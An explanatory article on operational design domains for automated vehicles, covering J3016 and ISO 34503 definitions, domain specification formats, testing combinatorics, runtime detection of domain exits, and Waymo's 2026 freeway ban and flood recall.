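# Operational design domains and step-by-step expansion, from self-driving cars to robots

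## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work, such as the roads, speeds, weather, hours and places. The idea comes from self-driving cars. Companies launched their first driverless services in small domains and widened those domains in stages. Regulators now write the domain into permits and sometimes narrow it later.

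For example, a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, will pick up a passenger on Oak Street in San Francisco on a dry day. But on Wednesday 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service across the Bay Area at about 11 in the morning, after heavy rain flooded the crossing of Oak and Cole streets and a Waymo car blocked traffic there for a while, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported. Customers who opened the app read that Waymo was "paused for now due to weather", according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo also doesn't offer rides to destinations outside its map, whatever the weather.

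The flood refusal probably was not a limit of the domain, and a refusal at the edge of the map often is not one either, although both look like limits.

### The definition and the terms it depends on

The usual definition comes from J3016, the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. J3016 defines the domain as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". Those conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent.

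A feature has one domain, however many variables describe it, and it works as designed only when all of them are within their limits at the same time. One of J3016's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. That vehicle is outside its domain after dark, even if it is on the base and driving at 20 miles per hour.

The manufacturer sets the domain, so it primarily describes the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, rather than how well it drives in them. A footnote in J3016 adds that the limits may reflect revenue or risk management rather than technology. A domain can therefore exclude conditions the car could handle, and it can also include some that the car doesn't handle well.

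Inside the domain, the system performs the driving task: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform that whole task while engaged. The task excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. Whoever dispatches the cars therefore decides whether to keep a fleet parked during a storm, and that decision is not part of the driving task as J3016 defines it.

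A failure in part of the system can interrupt the driving task, and so can a domain exit, which happens when conditions stop matching the domain during a trip. The response to either is called the fallback. It often ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the lowest possible risk. A car may reach this state by leaving the traffic lanes or returning to its depot, but stopping in its current path can also count. Such a stop may be the best available option for the passenger, but it holds up the traffic behind.

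Levels 3, 4 and 5 all involve a system that performs the entire driving task, and the domain and the fallback are what separate them:

| Level | Who performs the fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A person who stays ready to take over when the system requests it | Limited |
| 4 | The system, which reaches a minimal risk condition without human help | Limited |
| 5 | The system | Unlimited |

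A car with an unlimited domain can drive wherever, and in whatever conditions, a typically skilled person reasonably could. J3016 lists flooded roads, white-out snow and glare ice as conditions in which even a Level 5 car, which has an unlimited domain, might have to pull over and wait. If a robotaxi avoids a flooded street, we therefore learn little about its domain, because a sensible human driver would avoid it too.

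The level alone is also a poor guide to how capable a system is. Driverless airport shuttles reached Level 4 decades ago, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that must handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International therefore says that an accurate description of a feature must include both its level and its domain.

### Five terms and one stretch of freeway

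On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The closed stretch was on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Five terms that people often confuse apply differently to that stretch of road.

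On paper, the three cars failed well inside Waymo's design domain. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the domain the DMV approved in November 2025, which covers freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it excludes for driverless operation is widespread snow or ice on the road. The statement makes no exception for roadworks.

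The target operational domain is what a car may actually meet on that road, including closed lanes, workers and construction equipment. BSI (2023), the British standards body, takes the term from the international standard ISO 34503 and notes that the place of deployment may have conditions outside the design domain. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, nevertheless lists "target operational domain" as a synonym of the design domain. This is a bad mistake for a glossary, because it hides the difference between the conditions a car may meet and those it was designed to handle.

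Since 11 November, Waymo's freeway service has also been under an operating restriction, a limit narrower than the approved domain. The California DMV imposed it in that state, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo then chose to stop commercial freeway rides in its other markets. The effect on passengers is the same in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo can lift the limit in Phoenix whenever it chooses.

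The pause for the San Francisco flood also seems to be an operating restriction. Waymo's statement allows operation in "all rain, fog, and other conditions" and does not mention floods, but it separately lets the company restrict operations in certain weather. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes the same practice from that spring, when Waymo said it may pause service if flash flooding is possible.

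The service area is the part of the map where customers can get a ride now. Waymo's no longer includes Route 101, but the company still serves surface streets in California. A service area tends to expand later than the domain, partly for reasons unrelated to driving. In November 2025 the DMV approved an area covering the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) found no rollout plan for most of it. Paid rides there also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which gave it in August 2026. Waymo said expansion would still be "gradual", according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026). The company still had to set up depots and charging, according to Curry's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across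 California* (2026).

A geofence is a boundary on a map that software keeps the vehicle from crossing. The DMV's order could be carried out by drawing one across the on-ramps of Route 101. It could apply only to driverless cars and leave the road open to cars with a trained specialist at the wheel, which Waymo says it is still testing on freeways. A geofence can enforce a domain, a restriction or a service area, and an onlooker cannot tell which. J3016 gives the example of a car that could drive every road in the United States but stays inside the country for legal or business reasons. SAE International would still class it as Level 5, so a car can have a geofence without having any domain limits. A geofence also cannot enforce much of an ordinary domain, because conditions such as fog and darkness have no fixed place on the map.

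### Why operators start small

The argument for launching self-driving cars in a small domain, instead of waiting until they can drive everywhere, depends on four premises.

A smaller domain contains fewer situations for the system to handle. The airport shuttle is the extreme case. Its course is fixed and barriers keep other traffic out, and SAE International attributes the relative ease of automating it to that structure. A smaller domain makes automation easier only if its boundary keeps the hard situations out. A rule against freeways removes high-speed merging, for example, but a child could still run into the street.

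There is also less to test. Conditions multiply, so an invented domain with four kinds of road, four kinds of weather, and both day and night has 32 combinations. Cut it to one kind of road and two kinds of weather and four remain. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems, sets out what the maker must then show:

- the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions;
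- it detects when those conditions no longer hold;
- it then reaches a safe state, by handing over to a human driver or by stopping.

Testers use the boundary to determine what their simulations and datasets have to cover, and if the evidence is insufficient, the maker can narrow the boundary. Both depend on a good description of the domain. Hawkins warns that a condition left out of the description may also be left out of the safety work, and that none of the published checklists can guarantee completeness.

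The third premise is that a bounded operation limits harm. A faulty system on a few streets exposes fewer people than the same system across a country, and low speeds make many crashes less severe. A bounded operation is also easier to cut back. The California ban, for example, ended driving on freeways but let it continue on city streets. This premise holds only if the vehicles stay inside the boundary and someone notices the fault while the operation is still small.

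Finally, operating inside the boundary is supposed to teach the operator what it must know before expanding the domain. Waymo says that it completes a "thorough validation process" before it begins driverless operation in any new area, and it calls its overall approach "incremental expansion". Hawkins likewise recommends refining the domain with experience, for example when a sensor turns out to be sensitive to a particular kind of light. Experience inside the domain can justify widening it only if it helps predict performance in the new conditions, and a million miles on dry roads are little evidence of how a car will drive on ice.

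### How the term entered standards and law

The practice predates the term "operational design domain". In 2013 the German Federal Highway Research Institute published a scheme of automation levels that had no level for unlimited driving. SAE International largely adopted the scheme for the first edition of J3016, in January 2014, and added Level 5. That edition called the domain a "driving mode", a term SAE International later rejected because it left out many of the relevant conditions. The June 2018 edition had the present wording, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces. An international version of J3016 followed in 2021.

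J3016 is voluntary, but California's regulations are binding. They define the operational design domain much as J3016 does, and they require a manufacturer to identify one when it applies to deploy driverless cars on public roads. The manufacturer may not enlarge the domain's geographic area until the DMV approves the change, as Huneycutt (2026) explained in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, the letter that approved Waymo's wider paid service.

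J3016 covers only motor vehicles on roads. A car's domain can be a list of places and conditions partly because the driving task hardly changes between trips. Some robots now run on a learned policy, a neural network trained on data to turn sensor input, and often a spoken or written instruction, into movements. Such a robot might stay in one kitchen all day and still face new tasks and unfamiliar objects. Which of the four premises still hold when the machine handles objects and takes instructions?

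## How a domain is specified

The argument for starting small assumes that someone can define the boundary precisely. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, provides a vocabulary for this to makers of automated vehicles. The standard contains a taxonomy of operating conditions and requirements for the format of a definition, but it doesn't cover how to test a condition or how a car should monitor it.

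### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

The taxonomy has three main branches:

| Branch | What belongs to it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things with a fixed location | Road types, lanes, signs, surfaces, junctions, bridges, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, light, particles in the air and data connections | Rain, wind, fog, darkness, mobile signal |
| Dynamic elements | Things that move | Other traffic, pedestrians, animals, the car's own speed |

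A thing with a fixed location counts as scenery even if it changes. A draft of the standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), gives the example of a bridge that opens for ships but stays in place. In a freeway construction zone, the closed lanes are scenery and the workers are dynamic elements.

Much of this comes from Britain. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually called PAS 1883, already had the three branches and fed into the ISO standard. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025. Its successor, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), explains how to apply the ISO standard. The 2020 edition is still useful because it defines categories with numbers. For example, it suggests five classes of rain, from light (under 2.5 millimetres an hour) to cloudburst (over 100). It also requires users to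 state the period and area over which rain was measured, since a modest average can hide a heavy burst where the car is.

Snow is harder to define. BSI classes it by how far a person can see, and calls it heavy when visibility drops below 500 metres. In its notes on fog and smoke, BSI says that visibility is a human measure that applies directly only to sensors that work in visible light, and a radar may be affected differently.

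A specification can be general or detailed, but a general term includes every condition it covers. Under the ISO draft, a maker that writes "rain" has included cloudbursts, even if it didn't consider them. If the system can handle only light rain, the maker has to specify light rain.

### Permitted, excluded and conditional

BSI's annex shows two ways to write a domain. One is a checklist with a row for each attribute and a "yes", a "no" or a limit beside it. The other uses fixed sentence forms, with one list after "we allow" and another after "we do not allow", followed by exceptions. BSI's worked example allows motorways but not minor roads, and the sentence version adds an exception that rules out motorways in rainfall. The checklist can't express that exception because road type and weather are in separate rows.

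Conditional limits can be quite detailed. The ISO draft mentions a system with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. It also allows limits on duration, such as a maximum of two minutes of heavy rain.

BSI's guide to specifying domains also reproduces the domain of a real trial, on shared paths in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicles could operate by day or night, in wind up to 15 metres per second, rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, and light or moderate snow. The checklist version permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the sentence version permits both without mentioning depth. Two engineers working from the different versions would therefore test under different conditions.

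A specification also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only what they list, from permissive ones, which include everything they don't exclude. If a car meets a street festival and the specification doesn't mention festivals, the car has left its domain under a restrictive definition. Under a permissive one it is still inside, and the maker has in effect claimed to have designed for festivals. Restrictive definitions are more cautious, but a car on a busy city street would probably often meet something unlisted and so leave its domain.

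### A domain that a computer can check

ASAM (2025), an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released a common format called OpenODD in April 2025. Engineers can write a domain as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values, and convert between the two. Volkswagen is among the early users. In 2026, the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reported on a talk by a Volkswagen engineer about applying OpenODD at MOIA America, the group's autonomous-mobility affiliate.

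Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, give an example for a parking assistant in a format close to OpenODD. In shortened form, it looks like this:

```yaml
supported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    parking_lot_length: > 12 m
    is_curve: true
unsupported:
  INCLUDE_AND:
    surface: [puddle, snow_covered]
    location: [on_shoulder, partly_on_subject_vehicle_lane]
parking:
  INCLUDE_AND: [supported]
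  EXCLUDE_OR: [unsupported]
```

`INCLUDE_AND` requires every condition beneath it to hold. If a condition has several values in brackets, any one of them is enough. `EXCLUDE_OR` rejects a situation that matches any of the blocks it lists.

Rafie and colleagues check this domain against a parking space that is 13 metres long, on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder of the road. Their tool turns the domain and the situation into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether both can be true together. The space meets the supported conditions because it is longer than 12 metres and on a curve. It also meets the unsupported conditions because snow is a listed surface and the shoulder is a listed location, so the solver rejects it.

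The same file would accept a snow-covered space that is neither on the shoulder nor partly in the car's lane, because the unsupported block excludes a space only if both its surface and its location are bad. If the author meant to exclude all snow, this is a serious mistake, and the solver would not find it because the file doesn't contradict itself.

Skoglund and colleagues built a similar check in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template caps the speed limit at 30, and when they entered 31 the program stopped with an error. The check catches typing mistakes and departures from the template, but it doesn't help decide whether 30 was the right cap.

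Changes to the language can also cause errors. If a later version changed the threshold between moderate and heavy rain, an old file would allow different weather even though nobody had edited it. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) therefore recommends tying every description to a single version of the language and showing users any change in meaning when they migrate to another.

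### Waymo's statement, line by line

The domain statement that the California Public Utilities Commission published in August 2026, with its approval of Waymo's wider service, is much looser than any of these examples. It covers two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, and has six lines:

| Line | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Roadway type | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | Surfaces, junctions, roadworks |
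| Speed range | All speed limits | The car's own top speed |
| Weather | All rain, fog and "other conditions", except driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road | How much snow or ice is "widespread" |
| Time of day | All hours | Nothing |
| Dynamic operating parameters | Whatever limits Waymo sets at the time | The limits themselves |
| Geographic area | The area on the approved map, which Waymo may narrow | Where cars run on a given day |

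The weather line contains the only firm exclusion, which rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated on the road. Snow that melts as it lands is not excluded, and a car with a trained driver may still operate when snow or ice has accumulated. Waymo adds that its system tends to slow down as fog thickens or rain increases, but it gives no speed or visibility at which this happens, so outsiders have no threshold to test against.

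Under the ISO draft's rule for general terms, "all rain" would include a cloudburst of more than 100 millimetres an hour, at least ten times the limit for the vehicles in the London park. Waymo uses California's definition of a domain rather than ISO's, so the rule doesn't apply to Waymo. There is no line for other road users, who make up a large part of ISO's dynamic elements.

Most of the practical limits must be in the statement's line on dynamic operating parameters, which reserves Waymo's right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo designed the cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside the "applicable operating parameters". The statement gives no values for these parameters.

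One can learn very little from the written domain about where and when the cars run. On 18 November 2026, it still permitted driving on freeways and in any rain, although the freeway ban and the storm pause were both in force. Waymo had changed only the map in its domain descriptions since the application that the DMV approved in March 2025.

In *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024) consider the ISO taxonomy too detailed for comparing systems and propose a short code for domains. In their code, Waymo's statement would be roughly `US | * | * | NRF | * | none`. The asterisks stand for any road users, any road type and any speed, and `NRF` stands for night, rain and fog. The code omits the map but little else from Waymo's statement.

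This falls short of the industry's own guidance. The AVSC, an industry consortium, says in its *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* that makers should be specific enough to meet the needs of regulators and road operators, as well as customers' expectations. OpenODC, an open registry based on a 2025 Chinese national standard, began as a response to the complaint that every carmaker declares conditions in its own format, so regulators cannot compare them directly.

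This looseness is useful in a permit. The statement sets an outer limit, so Waymo can narrow its operations within minutes when a storm arrives, without applying for approval. But a city that wants to know whether driverless cars will use a particular road tonight would need the current operating parameters, which the permit does not include.

### Counting the combinations

A precise specification can have too many combinations to test. The small invented domain has 32, but a realistic one has far more. Twelve attributes with 4 possible values each give 4¹², or 16,777,216, combinations. At one minute per test, trying each combination once would take about 32 years.

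Real taxonomies are no smaller. PAS 1883 suggests 5 classes of rain, 3 of snow and 13 of wind. Adding "no rain" and "no snow" gives 6 × 4 × 13 = 312 weather combinations. Including the 3 levels of daylight, 7 types of drivable area and 15 kinds of junction in PAS 1883 brings the total to 98,280, not counting pedestrians. Some of these combinations cannot occur, such as a mini-roundabout on a motorway, but removing them still leaves far too many.

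Software testers often shrink such a space by covering every pair of values rather than every full combination. The 12 attributes have 1,056 pairs of values. Each test covers 66 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet road, a low sun and a faded lane marking.

The list of attributes has no natural end. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list factors they had found relevant to validating an automated vehicle. These cover the domain, what the car must detect and respond to, the manoeuvres it must perform and the faults it must manage. The objects include funeral processions, street dining, draft animals and low-flying aircraft, and the events include attempted carjackings and chairs that residents put out to reserve a parking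 space. Koopman and Fratrik don't give a total number, but they offer a starting point for a public master list, so that each company doesn't have to rediscover the same omissions.

ASAM concludes in its concept paper for OpenODD that a domain can be complete only relative to a chosen taxonomy, meaning that its author has placed every attribute in that taxonomy inside or outside the boundary. The taxonomy can never be exhaustive. The world it describes also keeps changing, as *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) points out, so even a very good taxonomy will become outdated.

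### Describing a domain by probabilities

A list of permitted conditions does not show that a car will meet fog far more often than a funeral procession. Koopman and Fratrik wanted a domain to include the expected distribution of rare elements such as toll booths and police stops, according to Hawkins's summary of their paper. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) goes much further, attaching probabilities to the whole description.

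He explains why this is needed using the example of a system that tells cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and gets 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers did careful work on the right categories, but neither measured the accuracy a German customer should expect. Covering every pair of conditions wouldn't fix this, because the test set still wouldn't reflect how often each condition occurs.

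Wiesbrock's method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the domain and their attributes. It then adds how often each value occurs on its own, such as how many days are rainy, and describes dependencies, such as temperature rising in summer. An algorithm combines these into a joint probability model, from which testers can draw random situations in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains.

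With random sampling, the number of tests needed is the same whether the domain has a hundred combinations or 16.8 million. About 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 situations.

However, a sample in realistic proportions contains few rare situations. If a horse is loose on the road in 1 of every 100,000 situations, those 3,000 tests have only about a 3% chance of including one. Testers would still need to seek out dangerous cases and weight the results afterwards. The probabilities also vary by place. Two cities can have the same permitted weather but very different amounts of fog, so a company that expands its map needs a new model even when no category changes. Someone also has to estimate all of these frequencies, including those of rare situations for which there is little data.

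### Failures that don't follow the named boundary

The probabilistic model still uses categories that people chose, such as rain, junctions and pedestrians. A boundary based on these categories keeps a car out of conditions where it fails only if the categories separate those conditions from the ones where it works. Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that for machine learning they often don't.

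Ryan and McDermid compare neural networks with ordinary physical components. An engineer can build a part to work in a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the patterns it has learned may not correspond to anything in the specification. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that an object detector labelled as a bus. ISO's taxonomy covers buildings and weather, but it has no attribute for images painted on walls. A car could be on a permitted street, at a permitted speed, on a clear day, and still brake because it mistook street art for a bus.

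The other example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The driving system had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost track of the person's path. Pedestrians and bicycles are standard categories in any urban domain, so listing them more carefully would not have helped.

Conversely, specifications give a lot of attention to fog and rain, which are hard for people but may not be as hard for a network. Ryan and McDermid think that a tighter human description will at best "plug a few more holes" and at worst create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained network to find where it fails, then design protections against those failures. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Their paper is a short position statement without measurements, so it doesn't show what share of real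 failures lies outside the named categories.

Even so, the objection is strong against treating a car's presence inside the domain as evidence that it will drive well there. It is weaker against using the domain to limit harm, because keeping cars off freeways lowers the speed of any crash, whatever caused the network's error.

Defenders of the practice can reply that makers don't have to get the boundary right the first time. The ISO draft expects makers to widen or narrow the domain during development and lets them add attributes. If failures cluster on streets with murals, the maker can exclude those streets until a new version passes its tests. The maker may not need to identify the cause of failures to set a boundary. Skoglund and colleagues cite a method by Lee and others that maps geographic regions by their assessed risk and includes only those with acceptable risk in the domain.

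California's freeway ban shows how imprecise such a revision can be. The ban was a response to failures in a construction zone. Higher speeds may justify treating freeways differently, but the ban covers many miles of open freeway where nothing had gone wrong, and the cars may still meet roadworks on city streets.

The reply also depends on failures having already happened, and on somebody recognising what they have in common. This takes a long time when failures are rare, and some will injure people before anyone sees a pattern. Retraining makes this harder. Ryan and McDermid point out that an update intended to close one gap can substantially change where the network works, and that the safety measures around it then need changing too. Failure data from before the update may no longer show where the network fails.

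A revised boundary also has to be defined by something the car can perceive. The ISO draft requires this of every attribute, which is hard to meet for a condition such as the depth of water on a road.

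## How a vehicle detects the edge of its domain and what it does there

A car can stay inside its domain in two ways. The operator's software can keep it away from excluded conditions before a trip begins, or the car can notice during the trip that conditions have changed and respond. A robotaxi relies on both, in a loop with four steps:

1. Before the trip, software applies limits from the map, the planned route and the weather forecast.
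2. During the trip, sensors measure the conditions around the car.
3. The driving system decides whether those conditions still match the domain.
4. If they don't, the car takes another route, slows down, asks a distant human for help or stops.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. In the incident that led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles in 2026, the car detected flood water on the road but kept driving.

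### Limits applied before the trip

A geofence enforces limits on where a car can drive, so a car that must avoid freeways doesn't need to recognise them. A clock can likewise enforce limits on when it can drive.

An operator can also respond to bad weather before it arrives. Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather and adjusts its operations accordingly. This method is coarse because a forecast may cover a whole city for several hours, so a pause based on it also stops service on streets that stay dry.

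The edge of the domain is less obvious when it depends on the data connection, because a car can measure its signal where it is but not around the next corner. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a route planner for teleoperated vehicles, which a distant human controls directly. The planner chooses only roads with good enough network performance and adjusts the vehicle's speed to that performance.

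| Condition | What can enforce the limit | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, edge of the service area, road known to flood | Map | The map is out of date |
| Storm, very high tide | Forecasts and public alerts | The forecast is wrong or too coarse |
| Standing water, fog, closed lane, dark traffic light | The car's own sensors | The car misses the condition, or sees it where it doesn't exist |
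| Data connection | Coverage map before the trip, the car's modem during it | The network fails for many cars at once |

### Sensing conditions during the trip

The car needs a detector for every condition in the third row. Training a separate one for each would take an enormous amount of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, could recognise domain conditions without extra training.

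The researchers collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs. They measured recall, the share of images for which a model named the right concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given a plain list of all the labels, and 0.73 when the task was split among five prompts, each written for an "expert" in one category and containing step-by-step instructions. The five-prompt version needs about 24,000 tokens of text per image and sends the image five times, which would be slow and expensive in a moving car.

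Two prompts that sound more careful did worse than the plain list. Asking the model to recheck its own answers reduced recall to 0.36. Asking it to identify the road type first, and then only the conditions that belong on that type of road, reduced recall to 0.22, because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as good as GPT-4o with the best prompt, and two open models were worse. Ünal and colleagues call a recall of 0.73 "insufficient" for a stand-alone onboard sensor. At that recall, a model misses more than a quarter of the conditions, even though people picked the images to show them clearly and most were taken in daylight. Newer models may well score higher, but for now Ünal and colleagues recommend using such models offline, for example to check a route before a car drives it. That would move some conditions from the third row of the table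 to the first.

A car could also estimate how reliable its own perception is in the current conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a method for this, built around automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself after the driver gets out. The main hazard is that the car's object detector misses a pedestrian.

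They first identified the conditions that could contribute to that hazard and gave each one numerical ranges. Heavy rain, for example, starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the densest class of fog means visibility below 60 metres. They then connected these conditions in a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. Other variables describe how well the training data covered the relevant situations, how adequate the tests were and how uncertain the detector's output is. They estimated this uncertainty by running the same input through the detector several times, with random parts of the detector switched off each time. If the outputs vary a lot, the uncertainty is high.

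While the car drives, its current weather, road type and speed enter the network as evidence *e*. The network then updates the probability of the outcome *q*, such as correct detection, by Bayes' rule:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

This partly answers Ryan and McDermid's objection that named conditions don't match the places where a neural network fails, because the score also includes the network's own uncertainty. But the evidence for the method is thin. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran it in a driving simulator and showed that it produces a confidence value. They did not report how often a low value came before a failure. The method also relies on experts for its initial probabilities.

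They also used simulation data to learn more exact boundaries, but two of their published rules contradict each other. With the same light, fog and sun, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour in rain falling at one centimetre an hour is outside the domain under one rule and inside it under the other.

### Missed exits and false alarms

A detector can miss a domain exit, so that the car keeps driving in conditions its makers excluded, or raise a false alarm, so that the car slows or stops unnecessarily. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces missed exits but increases false alarms.

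Ünal and colleagues measured both in a second test, on a public set of street images with common elements such as roads, buildings and standard signs. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that 1,000 of those elements were conditions outside a car's domain. The published rates would then give these results:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of exits detected) | 0.922 | 0.977 |
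| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Missed exits | 78 | 23 |
| False alarms | 202 | 399 |

Gemini would miss 55 fewer exits than GPT-4o but raise 197 more false alarms, or about 3.6 for each additional exit caught. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o because a false alarm can make a car stop unnecessarily, which is dangerous in dense traffic. On these numbers, they are right only if a missed exit is less than 3.6 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is plausible for a faded lane marking but not for a flooded road.

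Out-of-domain conditions are also much rarer on real roads than in sets of test images. If 100 of 100,000 stretches of road are outside the domain, a detector that catches 92 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will raise 999 false alarms, almost eleven for every correct one. A car that stopped at every alarm would be dangerous. A detector for rare conditions must therefore either have a very low false alarm rate or trigger a milder response than stopping.

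### Slowing, asking for help and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest response, and it can be enough when the limit depends on speed, such as a lower maximum speed in rain. Brettin and colleagues cite two proposals that build on this idea. One divides a domain into many small ones, each with its own way of driving, so that a car on ice drives more slowly and cautiously. The other shrinks the domain when a part fails, so that a car whose sensors have lost range can continue under tighter limits.

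Under J3016, a system can also continue briefly after a sudden change, such as bad weather or hidden lane lines, without this necessarily counting as a domain exit.

Before giving up on a trip, a robotaxi can use remote assistance, in which a distant human gives it advice or permission but doesn't steer. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, point out that the assistant can't take over a moving vehicle, so the vehicle has to stop first and may hold up traffic before anyone has looked at the problem. They consider teleoperation, or remote driving, better for roadworks and accidents because the remote driver can take control before the vehicle gets there. Hans works for Vay, a company that provides remote driving, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Teleoperation also needs a faster and steadier connection than remote assistance.

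Both kinds of help have a more serious problem when the vehicle is already outside its domain. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that can't cross a construction site by itself. A remote operator guides it in, and then the connection fails. The driving system is now in conditions it can't handle, so nobody can rely on it to stop safely. It might hit a worker or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

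They would allow remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system could bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without the connection. They illustrate this with a worked example rather than a road test. The rule is sensible, but it makes remote help much less appealing because it excludes the places where the car can't reach that condition on its own.

Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a teleoperated vehicle that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They concluded that, under their assumptions, braking this way can be unsafe. A minimal risk condition may be less risky than continuing to drive but still too risky.

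### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Nobody was hurt, but the water swept the car into Salado Creek, AccuWeather reported.

Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. On higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as expected when the fault is in shared software. It left the field for the cause blank.

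On the day of the incident, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for the whole fleet, without needing to bring any car into a workshop. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which cars were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Its Safety Board decided on a formal recall four days later.

These limits were only an interim remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy and required an amended report.

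Waymo's interim limits from April did not keep its cars off flooded roads. On 20 May, during heavy rain in Atlanta, a car carrying Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. Video showed another Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water almost up to its headlights. The limits targeted higher-speed roads, so they may not have covered these streets.

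Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported on 25 May. Waymo told AccuWeather that it would refine its operations in heavy rain and limit access to areas where flash floods could occur.

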